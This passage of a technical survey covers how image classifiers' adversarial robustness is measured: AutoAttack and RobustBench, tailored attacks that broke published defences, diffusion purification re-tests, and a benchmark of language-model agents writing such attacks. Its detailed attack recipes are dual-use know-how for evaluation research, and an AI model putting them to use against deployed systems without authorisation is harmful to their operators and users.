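2. At each checkpoint, halve the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss. Also halve it if the step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint and the highest loss found has not risen since.
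3. After halving, return to the image with the highest loss so far and continue from there.

The first checkpoint comes after 22% of the steps. Each later interval is three percentage points shorter than the one before, down to a minimum of 6%, so a run of 100 steps has checkpoints at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. With a budget of 8/255, the step size starts at 16/255 and can fall to 1/255 no earlier than step 70. Each move combines 75% of the new step with 25% of the previous move, which keeps the search from changing direction too abruptly.

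APGD requires the user to set only the number of steps. On 43 networks trained for ℓ∞ robustness, Croce and Hein compared it with six versions of PGD that used fixed step sizes. With cross-entropy as the loss, APGD reduced accuracy more than the best of the six on 32 networks. Most of the other 11 had masked gradients, and on those a fixed step size of 2ε worked best.

A better step size is no help if the gradient is zero. One CIFAR-10 network from 2019 had such large logits that the cross-entropy gradient rounded to zero for almost every colour value. APGD with cross-entropy left its accuracy at 79.7%, barely below its clean accuracy of 81.3%, while other attacks reduced it to about 41%. Croce and Hein therefore introduced a loss called the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

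DLR(x, y) = −(z_y − the highest wrong logit) ÷ (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

Here z_y is the correct class's logit, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. For logits of 2, 1 and 0 with the first class correct, the loss is −(2 − 1) ÷ (2 − 0) = −0.5. If an attack shifts the logits to 1.4, 1.6 and 0, the loss rises to 0.125, and a positive value means the network has misclassified the input. Multiplying all the logits by 10 changes neither result, so a defence cannot weaken this loss by inflating its logits.

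AutoAttack uses a targeted version of DLR, which pushes the image towards one chosen wrong class t:

targeted DLR(x, y) = −(z_y − z_t) ÷ (z₍₁₎ − (z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎) ÷ 2)

The targeted loss needs a different denominator because the target class may have the third-highest score. If the correct class ranks first and the target third, the original denominator equals z_y − z_t, so the loss is always −1 and its gradient is zero. The new denominator requires at least four classes. AutoAttack runs the targeted attack once for each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes, which on CIFAR-10 means every wrong class. In tests on colour photographs, the targeted attack found more errors than the untargeted version on 35 of 36 networks. On one of those 35, accuracy was 35.9% under the targeted attack, compared with 48.4% under the untargeted version.

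The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that causes an error instead of using the whole budget. At each step, it treats the border between the correct class and a target class as flat and moves the image towards that border. It also tries nine target classes, because an untargeted version needs a gradient for every class, which takes too much computation on datasets with hundreds of classes.

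Square Attack, the last of the four, uses no gradients. It changes random square patches of the image and keeps the changes that bring the network closer to an error, with a limit of 5,000 queries. The other three attacks take 100 steps per run, so an image that survives the whole suite has withstood 1,900 gradient-based steps across 19 runs, in addition to the 5,000 queries.

AutoAttack runs APGD with cross-entropy first, then targeted APGD, FAB and Square Attack, and gives each attack only the images that the earlier ones failed to break. This finds the worst-case result for each image with less computation than running every attack on every image. The RobustBench software guide by Croce and colleagues shows a shortened run on 50 images, of which the network classifies 46 correctly. APGD with cross-entropy breaks 19 of these and leaves 27, or 54% of the total. APGD with untargeted DLR then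 breaks one of the 27, which reduces robust accuracy to 52%. This single break does not measure the strength of DLR on its own, because DLR was not run on the 19 images that were already broken.

### The re-test of published defences

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 networks from 35 papers. The table shows five of their CIFAR-10 results, with budgets of 8/255 or 0.031. Each single-attack column gives the accuracy when that attack runs on every image.

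| Defence | Clean | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | AutoAttack | Originally reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.1% | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% | 47.0% |
| Neural level sets | 81.3% | 79.7% | 41.2% | 40.7% | 48.0% | 40.2% | 43.2% |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 92.8% | 59.1% | 33.6% | 31.2% | 64.2% | 29.4% | 58.6% |
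| k-Winners-Take-All | 79.3% | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% | 52.4% |
| Restricted hidden space | 89.2% | 8.2% | 1.1% | 0.7% | 33.9% | 0.3% | 32.3% |

No single attack was reliable on every network. The cross-entropy attack nearly failed on neural level sets, and FAB found no errors on k-Winners-Take-All, where Square Attack was the strongest. Targeted APGD came closest to being reliable, since it was never more than 12 points behind the best attack on any deterministic network, whereas each of the others was at least 59 points behind on at least one.

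For 48 of the 49 deterministic networks, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 of them and more than 30 for eight. For the remaining network, AutoAttack measured 52.84% and the designers measured 52.81%, but the designers had used 180 random restarts of 200 steps each, or 36,000 gradients per image.

The re-test also changed the ranking. Bilateral adversarial training went from almost 12 points above ordinary adversarial training in the reported results to almost 15 points below it under AutoAttack.

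Croce and Hein adapted the suite for nine classifiers with random components. They averaged 20 gradients at each APGD step (EOT) and used untargeted losses. They dropped FAB because its altered images lie so close to the border between classes that a little noise can undo the misclassification. All nine classifiers scored below their published figures, seven of them by more than 10 points.

Proofs of robustness offer a rare way to check how many errors AutoAttack misses. One handwritten-digit classifier in the re-test had a proved robust accuracy of at least 93.32%, and AutoAttack measured 93.96%, so it missed errors on at most 0.64% of the images. However, this check covers only a network trained to make proofs possible, and defences that disrupt gradients are harder for AutoAttack to evaluate.

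### The rules of RobustBench

RobustBench uses the suite to rank models publicly. Besides CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, it covers CIFAR-100, which is similar to CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. The ℓ∞ budget is 8/255 for both CIFAR datasets. Separate leaderboards rank models by average accuracy on images with common corruptions such as fog, which involve no attacker.

Croce and colleagues exclude three kinds of defence that often make attacks fail without making the network much more robust.

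- A network must in general have non-zero gradients. Without them, an evaluator has to use gradient-free attacks, which are usually weaker, or design a BPDA approximation by hand for each defence.
- A network must give the same output every time for the same input. Randomness makes attacks less effective, even EOT does not always compensate for it, and robust accuracy needs a different definition if the answer can vary.
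- A network must not solve an optimisation problem while it classifies an image. Computing gradients through such a loop is difficult or very expensive, and evaluators usually need a loss designed for the particular defence.

Croce and colleagues acknowledge that these rules may bias the leaderboard, but they consider unreliable scores the greater danger. They plan to lift the rules if someone develops a reliable standard test for the excluded defences. The rules also exclude some methods with robustness guarantees. Randomized smoothing, for example, is excluded because its votes depend on random noise.

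New entries need a public paper and a copy of the trained network, so that the organisers can run AutoAttack themselves. They may temporarily list a result as unverified if they don't have the network.

On the k-Winners-Take-All network, Square Attack lowered accuracy by more than 10 points beyond the gradient-based attacks, which suggested that the gradients were misleading. Using 30 random restarts instead of a single run of Square Attack lowered accuracy from 18.5% to 7.4%. Because of this case, AutoAttack now warns the user whenever Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond the gradient-based attacks.

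Outside researchers can submit results from stronger attacks, including adaptive ones. The leaderboard ranks networks by the lowest accuracy that any attack has achieved, which it lists as "best known robust accuracy" next to the AutoAttack score. In 2021, for example, a network with a component based on differential equations scored 71.28% under AutoAttack, well above the record at the time. The flag marked the result as unreliable, and adversarial examples made on a related network reduced the accuracy to 64.20%.

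### The CIFAR-10 record

The table shows how the best known accuracy at 8/255 in ℓ∞ has risen, according to RobustBench. The numbers in a name such as WideResNet-70-16 stand for the network's depth and width.

| Date | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy | Network | Extra training images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 59.53% | 89.69% | WideResNet-28-10 | from outside CIFAR-10 |
| October 2020 | 65.87% | 91.10% | WideResNet-70-16 | from outside CIFAR-10 |
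| March 2021 | 66.56% | 92.23% | WideResNet-70-16 | from outside CIFAR-10 |
| 2023 | 70.69% | 93.25% | WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million synthetic |
| 2023 | 71.07% | 93.27% | RaWideResNet-70-16 | 50 million synthetic |
| 2024 | 73.71% | 93.68% | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million synthetic |

All of these networks use adversarial training. The gains came mostly from more data and larger networks and, since 2023, from images generated by diffusion models. The 2024 network still ranked first in April 2026, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) also lists it first. The highest known figure on CIFAR-100 is 42.66%. For ℓ2 attacks on CIFAR-10, the record rose from 80.53% in late 2020 to 84.97%.

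A technique called MeanSparse appeared to break the CIFAR-10 record soon after it was set. It is added to a finished network and replaces small variations in the network's internal features with their average. This flattens the function in places and removes part of the gradient. An APGD attack that used BPDA to restore the gradient gave very different results from AutoAttack:

| Original network | Without MeanSparse | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, best known |
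|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

In all three cases, the technique appeared to help when tested with AutoAttack alone, but the best known results are lower than those of the unmodified networks. None of these entries has a warning flag. The flag compares Square Attack with the gradient attacks, so it cannot detect errors that both miss.

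RobustBench excludes randomised defences, but some newer papers report scores for them that are near or above its record. In *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026) trained a network of coupled oscillators, units whose states rotate and pull on one another, without adversarial examples. It scored 76.63% at 8/255 under the version of AutoAttack for randomised classifiers, with 20 gradients averaged per step. The best earlier result they cite for this kind of test is 71.29%. They treat RobustBench scores only as context because the attacks differ, so their result is not a new leaderboard record.

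Another random defence shows how much the choice of test can matter. In *A combination of noise and bilateral filters achieve supralinear and scalable adversarial robustness in CNNs*, Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026) add noise to each image and then smooth it with a filter that preserves edges. They report a robust accuracy 0.6 points above the previous best. For one of their smaller networks, the defence raised accuracy under standard AutoAttack from 58.28% to 67.24%. When the attack averaged over the noise, accuracy was 62.36%, so more than half of the apparent gain disappeared.

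### How far scale can raise the record

The 2024 record came from a study of how robustness grows with computing power. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, adversarially trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images. They fitted the loss on attacked test images with a formula that researchers also use for language models:

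loss = A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β + E

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and dataset grow, while E is a floor that remains at any scale. Bartoldson and colleagues let B and E depend on the quality of the synthetic images, because better images lower both the floor and the amount of data needed.

The formula helped them use computation more efficiently. The record had been 70.69%, held by a WideResNet-70-16. With about the same amount of training computation, they reached 71.59% with a network less than a third of its size. Their largest training run then reached 73.71%.

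The same formula predicts that accuracy levels off near 90%, even with unlimited synthetic images of perfect quality. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human performance would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end graphics processors, compared with a little over 10^21 operations for the record network. The exact figure is very uncertain because it is extrapolated across almost nine orders of magnitude from one family of networks. It also assumes current training methods, and a more efficient method could follow a different curve.

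### Images that people also misread

To find out why the curve levels off below 100%, Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 test images that the record network got wrong under AutoAttack. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 classified the attacked versions. The three people averaged about 64% correct. Assuming all the other 7,371 images would also be classified correctly, human accuracy on the full test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling for networks, and GPT-4's would be 85.31%.

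Bartoldson and colleagues counted an attacked image as valid if one of the four participants identified the original class with high confidence, or if at least two identified it with any level of confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of these, most participants made the same mistake as the network. For example, one attacked photograph of a horse no longer looked like a horse to them. The other invalid images showed no clear object.

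The definition of robust accuracy assumes that no allowed change alters the true label. If a change within 8/255 can make a picture of one animal look like another to people, that assumption fails. The benchmark still counts the original label as correct, so a network can get a perfect score only by disagreeing with people about the changed picture.

Without the 727 images, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%, and estimated human accuracy rises from 90.46% to 96.46%. The adjusted network score is probably too high, because Bartoldson and colleagues looked for invalid images only among the network's failures, and some of the attacked images it classified "correctly" may also have lost their original meaning. The attack produced these images for one network, so attacking another may invalidate different photographs.

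The study also probably overstates how many images the attack made unrecognizable. The participants misidentified more than a tenth of the unaltered originals, and the network misclassified 632 of the 10,000 test images before any attack. CIFAR-10 photographs are only 32 pixels wide, and some are hard to identify even unaltered. The 90% ceiling is a rough estimate because it is based on three participants, all from the research team. The evidence that some attacked images fool people is stronger, because every participant's accuracy fell by at least 21% between the originals and the attacked versions.

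### Arguments about a single standard

The best argument for a fixed attack suite is that, without one, researchers overestimated robustness in almost every paper that Croce and Hein re-tested, often by enough to reverse a ranking. A common test run by someone other than a defence's designers removes much of the freedom that produced those errors. It also lets researchers compare a new defence with dozens of others without repeating their experiments.

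The main drawback of using one budget is that it gives only one point on the robustness curve. Croce and colleagues note that some entries have other aims. One method tries to make each image's safety margin as large as possible instead of protecting all images up to the same distance. It scores 41.44% at 8/255, but that score does not show how it performs at smaller or larger budgets. A few networks use a budget of 0.031 (about 7.9/255) and are marked in a note on the leaderboard.

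A single perturbation budget is also a poor way to compare networks trained without robustness methods. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a study of many properties of image classifiers, used FGSM and PGD instead of AutoAttack because AutoAttack reduced nearly all such networks to below 10% accuracy. Weaker attacks spread the scores out, but part of the spread may come from the attacks missing adversarial examples more often on some networks than on others. Running a strong attack at smaller budgets would separate the networks without this problem.

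Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2021), in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, argue that changes of 8/255 are unrealistically large because they are easy to detect. Their detector splits an image into patterns of different frequencies and uses a simple classifier to recognise signs of tampering. AutoAttack fooled an undefended CIFAR-10 network on every image, but the detector caught every altered image. DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which look for the smallest successful change, fooled the network and escaped detection on 53% and 43% of images, respectively.

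AutoAttack's images also became easier to detect at higher resolution. The detector missed 11% of them when ImageNet pictures were reduced to 32 pixels across, compared with about 4% at 64 pixels. The miss rate for the Carlini–Wagner attack hardly changed. Lorenz and colleagues conclude that CIFAR-10 results may not carry over to practical systems with larger images.

Their experiment is good evidence that an attacker facing a detector should not use the whole budget, but weaker evidence against the benchmark, which measures what a classifier can withstand without a detector. The network had no robust training, so tiny changes were enough to fool it. A robust network requires larger changes, which may be easier to detect. The attacks were also not designed to avoid the detector, whereas a real attacker who knew about it would try to.

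Another limitation is that RobustBench tests each network only against the kind of change its designers trained it to resist, so a network with a high ℓ∞ score may still be vulnerable to attacks in other norms. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten networks from the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ leaderboard with ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks and reports that using several norms reveals failures that testing with one norm misses. However, some of its attack budgets are very large. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 lets an attacker change every colour value by up to 76 of the 255 steps, which can destroy much of the picture.

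Natural changes to images can reverse the ranking, putting an ordinary network ahead of adversarially robust ones. In an example from Croce and colleagues, an ordinary network classified 74.4% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under the heaviest artificial fog, while three ℓ∞-robust networks classified between 22.0% and 38.8% correctly. Adversarial training does help on average across the full set of corruptions that includes this fog. Croce and colleagues state that a good score on their benchmark does not guarantee safety in real use.

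Designers can also tailor defenses to a fixed test, even unintentionally. If they try many ideas and keep the one with the highest AutoAttack score, they may choose a defense whose weaknesses AutoAttack misses. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) varies the test by letting software choose the combination of attacks. RobustBench instead relies on outside researchers to attack its entries.

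Only five of the 98 defended CIFAR-10 networks in the leaderboard's ℓ∞ ranking have a best known accuracy more than 0.2 points below their AutoAttack score. All five have an unusual component. Two use MeanSparse, one mixes two networks, one contains a differential-equation block and one uses k-Winners-Take-All. Stronger tests have usually changed the scores of conventional adversarially trained networks by less than 0.1 points. The comparison is incomplete because many entries may never have faced a serious attack beyond AutoAttack, but it suggests that AutoAttack is more trustworthy for these conventional networks, which dominate the ranking, than for new designs.

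Researchers have also begun to omit parts of the suite. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* leaves out FAB because it was much less effective than the other attacks on the networks tested. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026), a study of fast adversarial training, ran all four attacks and found that FAB and Square Attack succeeded on no images where APGD had failed. Omitting these two attacks saves time on conventional networks, but they matter most where APGD fails. An evaluator who ran only the two APGD attacks on k-Winners-Take-All would also have missed the warning flag, which depends on Square Attack.

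## Attacks designed for one particular defence

An adaptive attack is one that an evaluator designs with knowledge of the defence under test. An unusual component in a defence can cause AutoAttack to miss errors. In an adaptive attack, the evaluator studies that component before designing the attack, as a real attacker could.

*PIPETTE* (2026), a study of attacks on language-model agents, notes that security researchers also call an attacker "adaptive" for refining an attack through repeated queries to the target. It suggests the term "iterative-adaptive" for this meaning and "defense-adaptive" for attacks designed for a particular defence. Research on image classifiers normally uses "adaptive" to mean the latter.

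### How an evaluator builds one

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr et al., 2020) describes attacks on thirteen published defences, including the attempts that failed. The evaluator first reads the defence's paper and source code to work out what the defence relies on and why existing attacks fail against it. The evaluator then chooses a loss that targets this weak point, keeps the attack as simple as possible, and checks that it has converged.

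One of the thirteen, a detector called The Odds are Odd, relies on the idea that random noise changes a network's output more for adversarial examples than for ordinary images. It measures how far the predicted class's logit leads the others, adds noise to the image, and rejects the image if the lead shrinks too much. Suppose an ordinary picture of a dog has a lead of 8 that noise reduces to 7. PGD pushes the lead of its wrong class as high as it can, perhaps to 30, and noise might then cut it to 15, a drop the detector can catch. The detector can also catch an attack that looks for the smallest successful change, because such an attack stops with a lead close to zero and noise easily restores the correct class.

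A successful attack therefore has to produce an image whose lead looks ordinary. Tramèr and colleagues took an unaltered image x_t from another class and searched for a change that gives the attacked image x′ nearly the same logits Z:

loss to minimise = ‖Z(x′) − Z(x_t)‖₂²

The designers had reported that the detector caught 71.4% of attacks at 8/255 on CIFAR-10. The new attack fooled the classifier every time, and the detector caught only 17% of the altered images. When Tramèr and colleagues also averaged this loss over the random noise, the detector caught none. The designers had also tried averaging, but they used PGD's ordinary loss, which still produced suspiciously large leads.

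A good loss rises only when the attack gets closer to success. Another of the thirteen defences, asymmetrical adversarial training, trains a separate detector for each class and, in one version, predicts the class whose detector gives the highest score. Its designers attacked it by maximising the highest score among the wrong classes. If "cat" is correct with a score of 5 and "dog" has 3, a change to the input that raises the scores to 8 and 6 increases this loss by 3 but doesn't change the prediction. Tramèr and colleagues instead maximised the target class's score minus the highest other score, which is −2 before and after that change. They targeted each wrong class in turn, and accuracy fell from 55% to 37%.

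Complicated defences can lead evaluators to design complicated attacks, in which every extra loss term is another place to make a mistake. One classifier combined three networks, four scoring terms per class, random sampling and a detector. Tramèr and colleagues found that only one of the four terms differed much between classes, so they ran PGD on that term alone. Accuracy fell below 5% on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. Although the attack was not designed to evade the detector, the detector caught only 20% of the altered digits and 10% of the altered photographs.

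The last check is whether the attack has finished searching. A defence called Ensemble Diversity trains several networks together and rewards them for disagreeing about the wrong classes. Its designers ran PGD for only ten steps. Tramèr and colleagues strengthened the attack one change at a time, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.01:

| Attack, with changes added in order | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original evaluation, 10 steps | 48.4% |
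| Step size three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three runs per image | 7% |
| A different attack on the remaining images | 5% |
| That attack repeated a few times | 0% |

A different attack, which starts from a misclassified image and moves towards the original like the Boundary Attack, succeeded where PGD had stalled. The defence's designers had also used several attacks, but three of them were closely related to PGD and tended to fail on the same images.

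### Thirteen defences re-tested

Tramèr and colleagues picked the thirteen defences from three leading machine-learning conferences, twelve for images and one for speech recognition. By their account, almost no defence papers included an adaptive attack in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. Most of the thirteen defences had survived adaptive attacks by their own designers, although Tramèr and colleagues found no such attack in three of the papers. They circumvented all thirteen with well-known techniques. The designers of twelve replied and confirmed the results.

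The table gives four of the CIFAR-10 results.

| Defence | ℓ∞ budget | Reported | Re-tested | Problem in the original test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All, adversarially trained | 8/255 | 50.0% | 0.16% | Gradients valid only over tiny distances |
| Error-correcting codes | 0.031 | 57% | under 5% | Numerically unstable logarithms |
| Mixup Inference | 8/255 | about 57% | 43.9% | Averaged finished attacks instead of gradients |
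| Asymmetrical adversarial training | 8/255 | 55% | 37% | Loss could rise without progress |

k-Winners-Take-All keeps only the largest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image alters which ones survive, so the loss jumps about. The new attack estimated its average slope over a wider area, using 20,000 random perturbations at each of 100 steps. The resulting 0.16% is far below what adversarial training achieves without this component.

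Mixup Inference blends each image with other images before classifying it. Its designers added it to an adversarially trained network that scores 42.5% on its own and 43.9% with Mixup Inference, so nearly all of the score comes from the adversarial training.

Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen defences they studied, but they chose those defences to illustrate different ideas, so the result does not estimate how many published defences would fail. The study is better evidence about how defences are evaluated. A common mistake was to test a new defence with an adaptive attack that had broken an earlier one, without adapting the attack to the new defence.

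### Purifying images with a diffusion model

Diffusion models generate pictures by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, turned one into a filter called DiffPure. It adds noise to the incoming image to drown out the attacker's change, removes the noise with the diffusion model, and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. If x_a is the attacked image, the noisy version is

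√α × x_a + √(1 − α) × η

where η is Gaussian noise and α falls from 1 towards 0 as the defence adds more of it. With too little noise the attacker's change survives, and with too much the diffusion model may restore a picture of something else.

The approach was attractive because it needs no retraining of the classifier and assumes nothing about the type of attack. On 512 CIFAR-10 images, Nie and colleagues reported 89.02% clean accuracy and 70.64% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. The best adversarially trained network of the same design, without extra data, had 65.24% under attack.

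To attack the whole system, an evaluator has to pass the gradient back through every denoising step, but storing all the steps takes too much memory. BPDA avoids this problem by ignoring the purifier in the backward pass, but *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) shows that diffusion purifiers substantially change even clean images, so the approximation is poor. Nie and colleagues measured 81.40% under BPDA and relied instead on the adjoint method, which obtains the gradient by solving a second equation. The adjoint method needs little memory, but its accuracy depends on a numerical solver.

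In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) replaced the adjoint method by computing gradients through a "surrogate" purifier, which removes the same amount of noise in fewer steps so that the calculation fits in memory. Accuracy under PGD with averaged gradients was 74.38% with the adjoint method and 46.84% with the surrogate. Accuracy under AutoAttack, the standard suite, was 63.60%, so using it alone would have missed much of the defence's weakness.

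Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, computed the full gradient by recalculating each denoising step when the backward pass needs it. They report faults in all earlier implementations of this method. In some, for example, rounding could make the forward and backward passes use slightly different time steps.

They also changed how the test handles randomness. DiffPure draws new noise each time, so the same altered image may fool the classifier on one attempt and not on the next. If each purification of an image has a 5% chance of causing an error, a single check will probably miss the error, but an attacker who submits the image ten times has a 40% chance of success. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, had already objected that a single check understates this risk.

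| DiffPure on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 | Gradient | Purified copies checked | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | adjoint | one | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim | surrogate | one | 46.84% |
| Kassis and colleagues | full | one | 48.05% |
| Kassis and colleagues | full | 20, all must be correct | 30.86% |
| Kassis and colleagues | full | 10, all must be correct | 17.19% |
| Kassis and colleagues | full | 10, majority decides | 39.45% |

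These tests used different classifiers, attack lengths and images, so their results are not directly comparable. Still, the surrogate and the full gradient give similar results when the evaluator checks one copy, although the full-gradient attack took only 10 steps and Lee and Kim's took 200. The tests with stricter rules for counting success gave the lower figures.

The strictness of the rule should depend on the application. A login system can block someone after ten attempts, but a spammer can keep trying. The 17.19% figure may be too harsh for either case, because the attack ran for up to 100 steps and checked ten copies at each one, giving each image up to 1,000 chances to fail. Some failures may have been unlucky draws that the attacker could not easily repeat.

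Majority voting filters out most such accidents, but it changes the defence, which must now purify every image ten times. Even so, 39.45% is well below the 66.56% that an adversarially trained network of the same design reached in 2021.

Kassis and colleagues conclude that attacks designed for diffusion purifiers have no advantage over standard ones with correct gradients, but their data are mixed. With the corrected gradients, Wang and colleagues' specialised attack left 10.16% accuracy on DiffPure under the ten-copy rule, compared with 17.19% for the standard attack. On another purifier, under majority voting, it was weaker than the standard attack by almost nine percentage points. An evaluator with enough compute should run both attacks and combine the results image by image.

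Randomness may also explain much of the original score. When Nie and colleagues removed the noise with a deterministic version of the same diffusion model, accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 70.64% to 39.86%. They took this as evidence that randomness strengthens the defence. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) gives an attacker knowledge of the random draws and concludes that these purifiers mainly evade the attack and can do little to remove its changes.

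Incorrect gradients can cause even larger errors in measured robustness. The purifier MimicDiffusion builds a new image from pure noise and uses the input only as a guide. Its designers reported 92.67% robust accuracy. The gradient through the guide requires second derivatives, which standard software does not compute by default. After Kassis and colleagues added them, robust accuracy was 25.78% with majority voting over 128 copies.

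Finally, Kassis and colleagues replaced the ℓ∞ limit with a limit on a perceptual measure of how different the image looks, and used smooth changes that spread over neighbouring pixels. This reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 3.13%, even with majority voting. Because the threat model is different, this figure does not replace the one at 8/255, but it counts against the claim that purification protects against unfamiliar attacks.

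*TARO* (2026) confirms that a version of DiffPure falls to 0.0% under this attack and reports that its own new purifier is substantially more robust. The evidence for the new purifier is weak so far, because the attack was designed for earlier purifiers and testing a new one may require a new attack.

### Ensemble Everything Everywhere

In 2024, Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed Ensemble Everything Everywhere, a defence that seemed to avoid the usual warning signs. It makes several noisy copies of an image at different resolutions and feeds them into one network together. Small classifiers attached to different layers each produce logits, and a rule called CrossMax combines them. CrossMax rescales the logits so that no single layer or class dominates, then takes, for example, the third-highest score for each class across the layers. A few layers with badly wrong scores should therefore not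 determine the prediction.

The designers reported 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 without adversarial training. They also showed that an unlimited attack on a blank image, with "cat" as the target class, produced an image with cat-like features. Adversarially trained networks often behave this way, and the result suggested that the gradients were useful.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) first tested the original attack. They retrained the network's last layer so that every image was certain to have an adversarial example within the budget, then checked how often the attack found one. It succeeded only 60% of the time, so its failures on the unmodified defence were poor evidence of robustness.

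They then built a stronger attack in stages. The most important change was to craft the altered images on a copy of the network that averages the layers' logits instead of using CrossMax, then test them on the real defence.

| Attack at 8/255 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Images crafted without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
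| Gradients averaged over the randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More steps and averaging, different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

Each figure comes from 100 images, but the drops are much larger than the sampling error. Zhang and colleagues trained these networks with the designers' public code because the larger networks behind the 72% claim were not available. Their results show that the method masks gradients but do not directly measure the robustness of the larger networks.

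Fort found a bug in the first version of this re-test that allowed changes up to ten times the permitted size. The attack ran in several stages and measured each stage's changes from the previous stage's result instead of from the original image. Fixing the bug raised the defence's measured accuracy, but not enough to support the original claim. Zhang and colleagues now save the altered images and check them with a separate program.

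### Tailored attacks or a common test

Tramèr and colleagues argue that no automated tool can evaluate every defence, because for any given attack someone can build a vulnerable defence that stops it. A defence can therefore pass a fixed suite by accident, as Ensemble Everything Everywhere did. AutoAttack had been tested on four of the thirteen defences they studied, and on two of these it succeeded only partly, while the tailored attacks succeeded completely. Many of the others reject suspicious inputs, and AutoAttack cannot directly handle defences that do this.

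The drawback of a tailored attack is that its result depends on who builds it. Different versions of k-Winners-Take-All scored 18.5% under AutoAttack, 9% under an existing attack that Pintor and colleagues repaired, and 0.16% under Tramèr and colleagues' attack. Two defences' scores are not comparable if experts spent a month attacking one and only an afternoon attacking the other. A defence's designers also have little incentive to keep trying to break their own work.

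Evaluators have no fixed point at which to stop improving an attack. Tramèr and colleagues stopped at 37% on asymmetrical adversarial training because the defence was simple and further steps and restarts removed only about one more point. That was reasonable, but another evaluator might have continued.

An evaluator can combine the two approaches by running the common suite for comparison, adding a tailored attack, and reporting the lower combined figure. RobustBench does this for the networks it accepts, but its rules exclude many of the defences where tailored attacks matter most.

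*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes a cycle of new defences and successful adaptive attacks that has lasted more than a decade. Adversarial training has held up, but it scales poorly to large models and transfers poorly between threat models.

### Language models as attackers

A language model that reads a defence's code and writes a new attack for it could combine the two approaches. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that measures how well language models do this. Carlini and Tramèr, who both worked on it, had argued in 2020 that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

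The benchmark has 75 implementations of image defences: 51 use research code from 46 papers, and 24 are published defences rewritten for a self-study course to be as easy to analyse as possible. An agent receives the code, a working version of the defence, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images, and may also see the paper. It must return altered images that stay within the budget. A defence counts as broken if its accuracy on the altered images falls below half its clean accuracy.

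General-purpose coding agents broke none of the research defences, so Carlini and colleagues built one that follows the steps a human expert would take. The table shows on how many of the 51 research implementations the agent completed each stage when it ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the most successful model on this part of the benchmark.

| Stage | Completed, out of 51 |
|---|---|
| Run the defence on an image and get class probabilities | 31 |
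| Make the calculation differentiable | 22 |
| Show with FGSM that the gradient is useful | 13 |
| Break the defence with a many-step attack | 11 |

In 29 of the 40 failures, the agent never obtained a usable gradient, often because it could not reproduce complicated image processing or find a differentiable substitute for part of the defence. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written in an old version of the TensorFlow library, because the agents kept calling functions that version did not have. One agent could not differentiate part of a defence and used the sum of the pixels as its gradient instead, which was useless for finding errors.

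The teaching examples gave a very different impression:

| Model | Teaching examples broken | Research code broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |

The model that did better on the exercises did worse on real code, so success on simplified problems was a poor guide to practical ability. The paper's counts for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on research code vary between 6 and 9 of 51, but the gap is large either way. A perfect score may be impossible because some networks in the collection are adversarially trained and may keep more than half of their clean accuracy under any attack.

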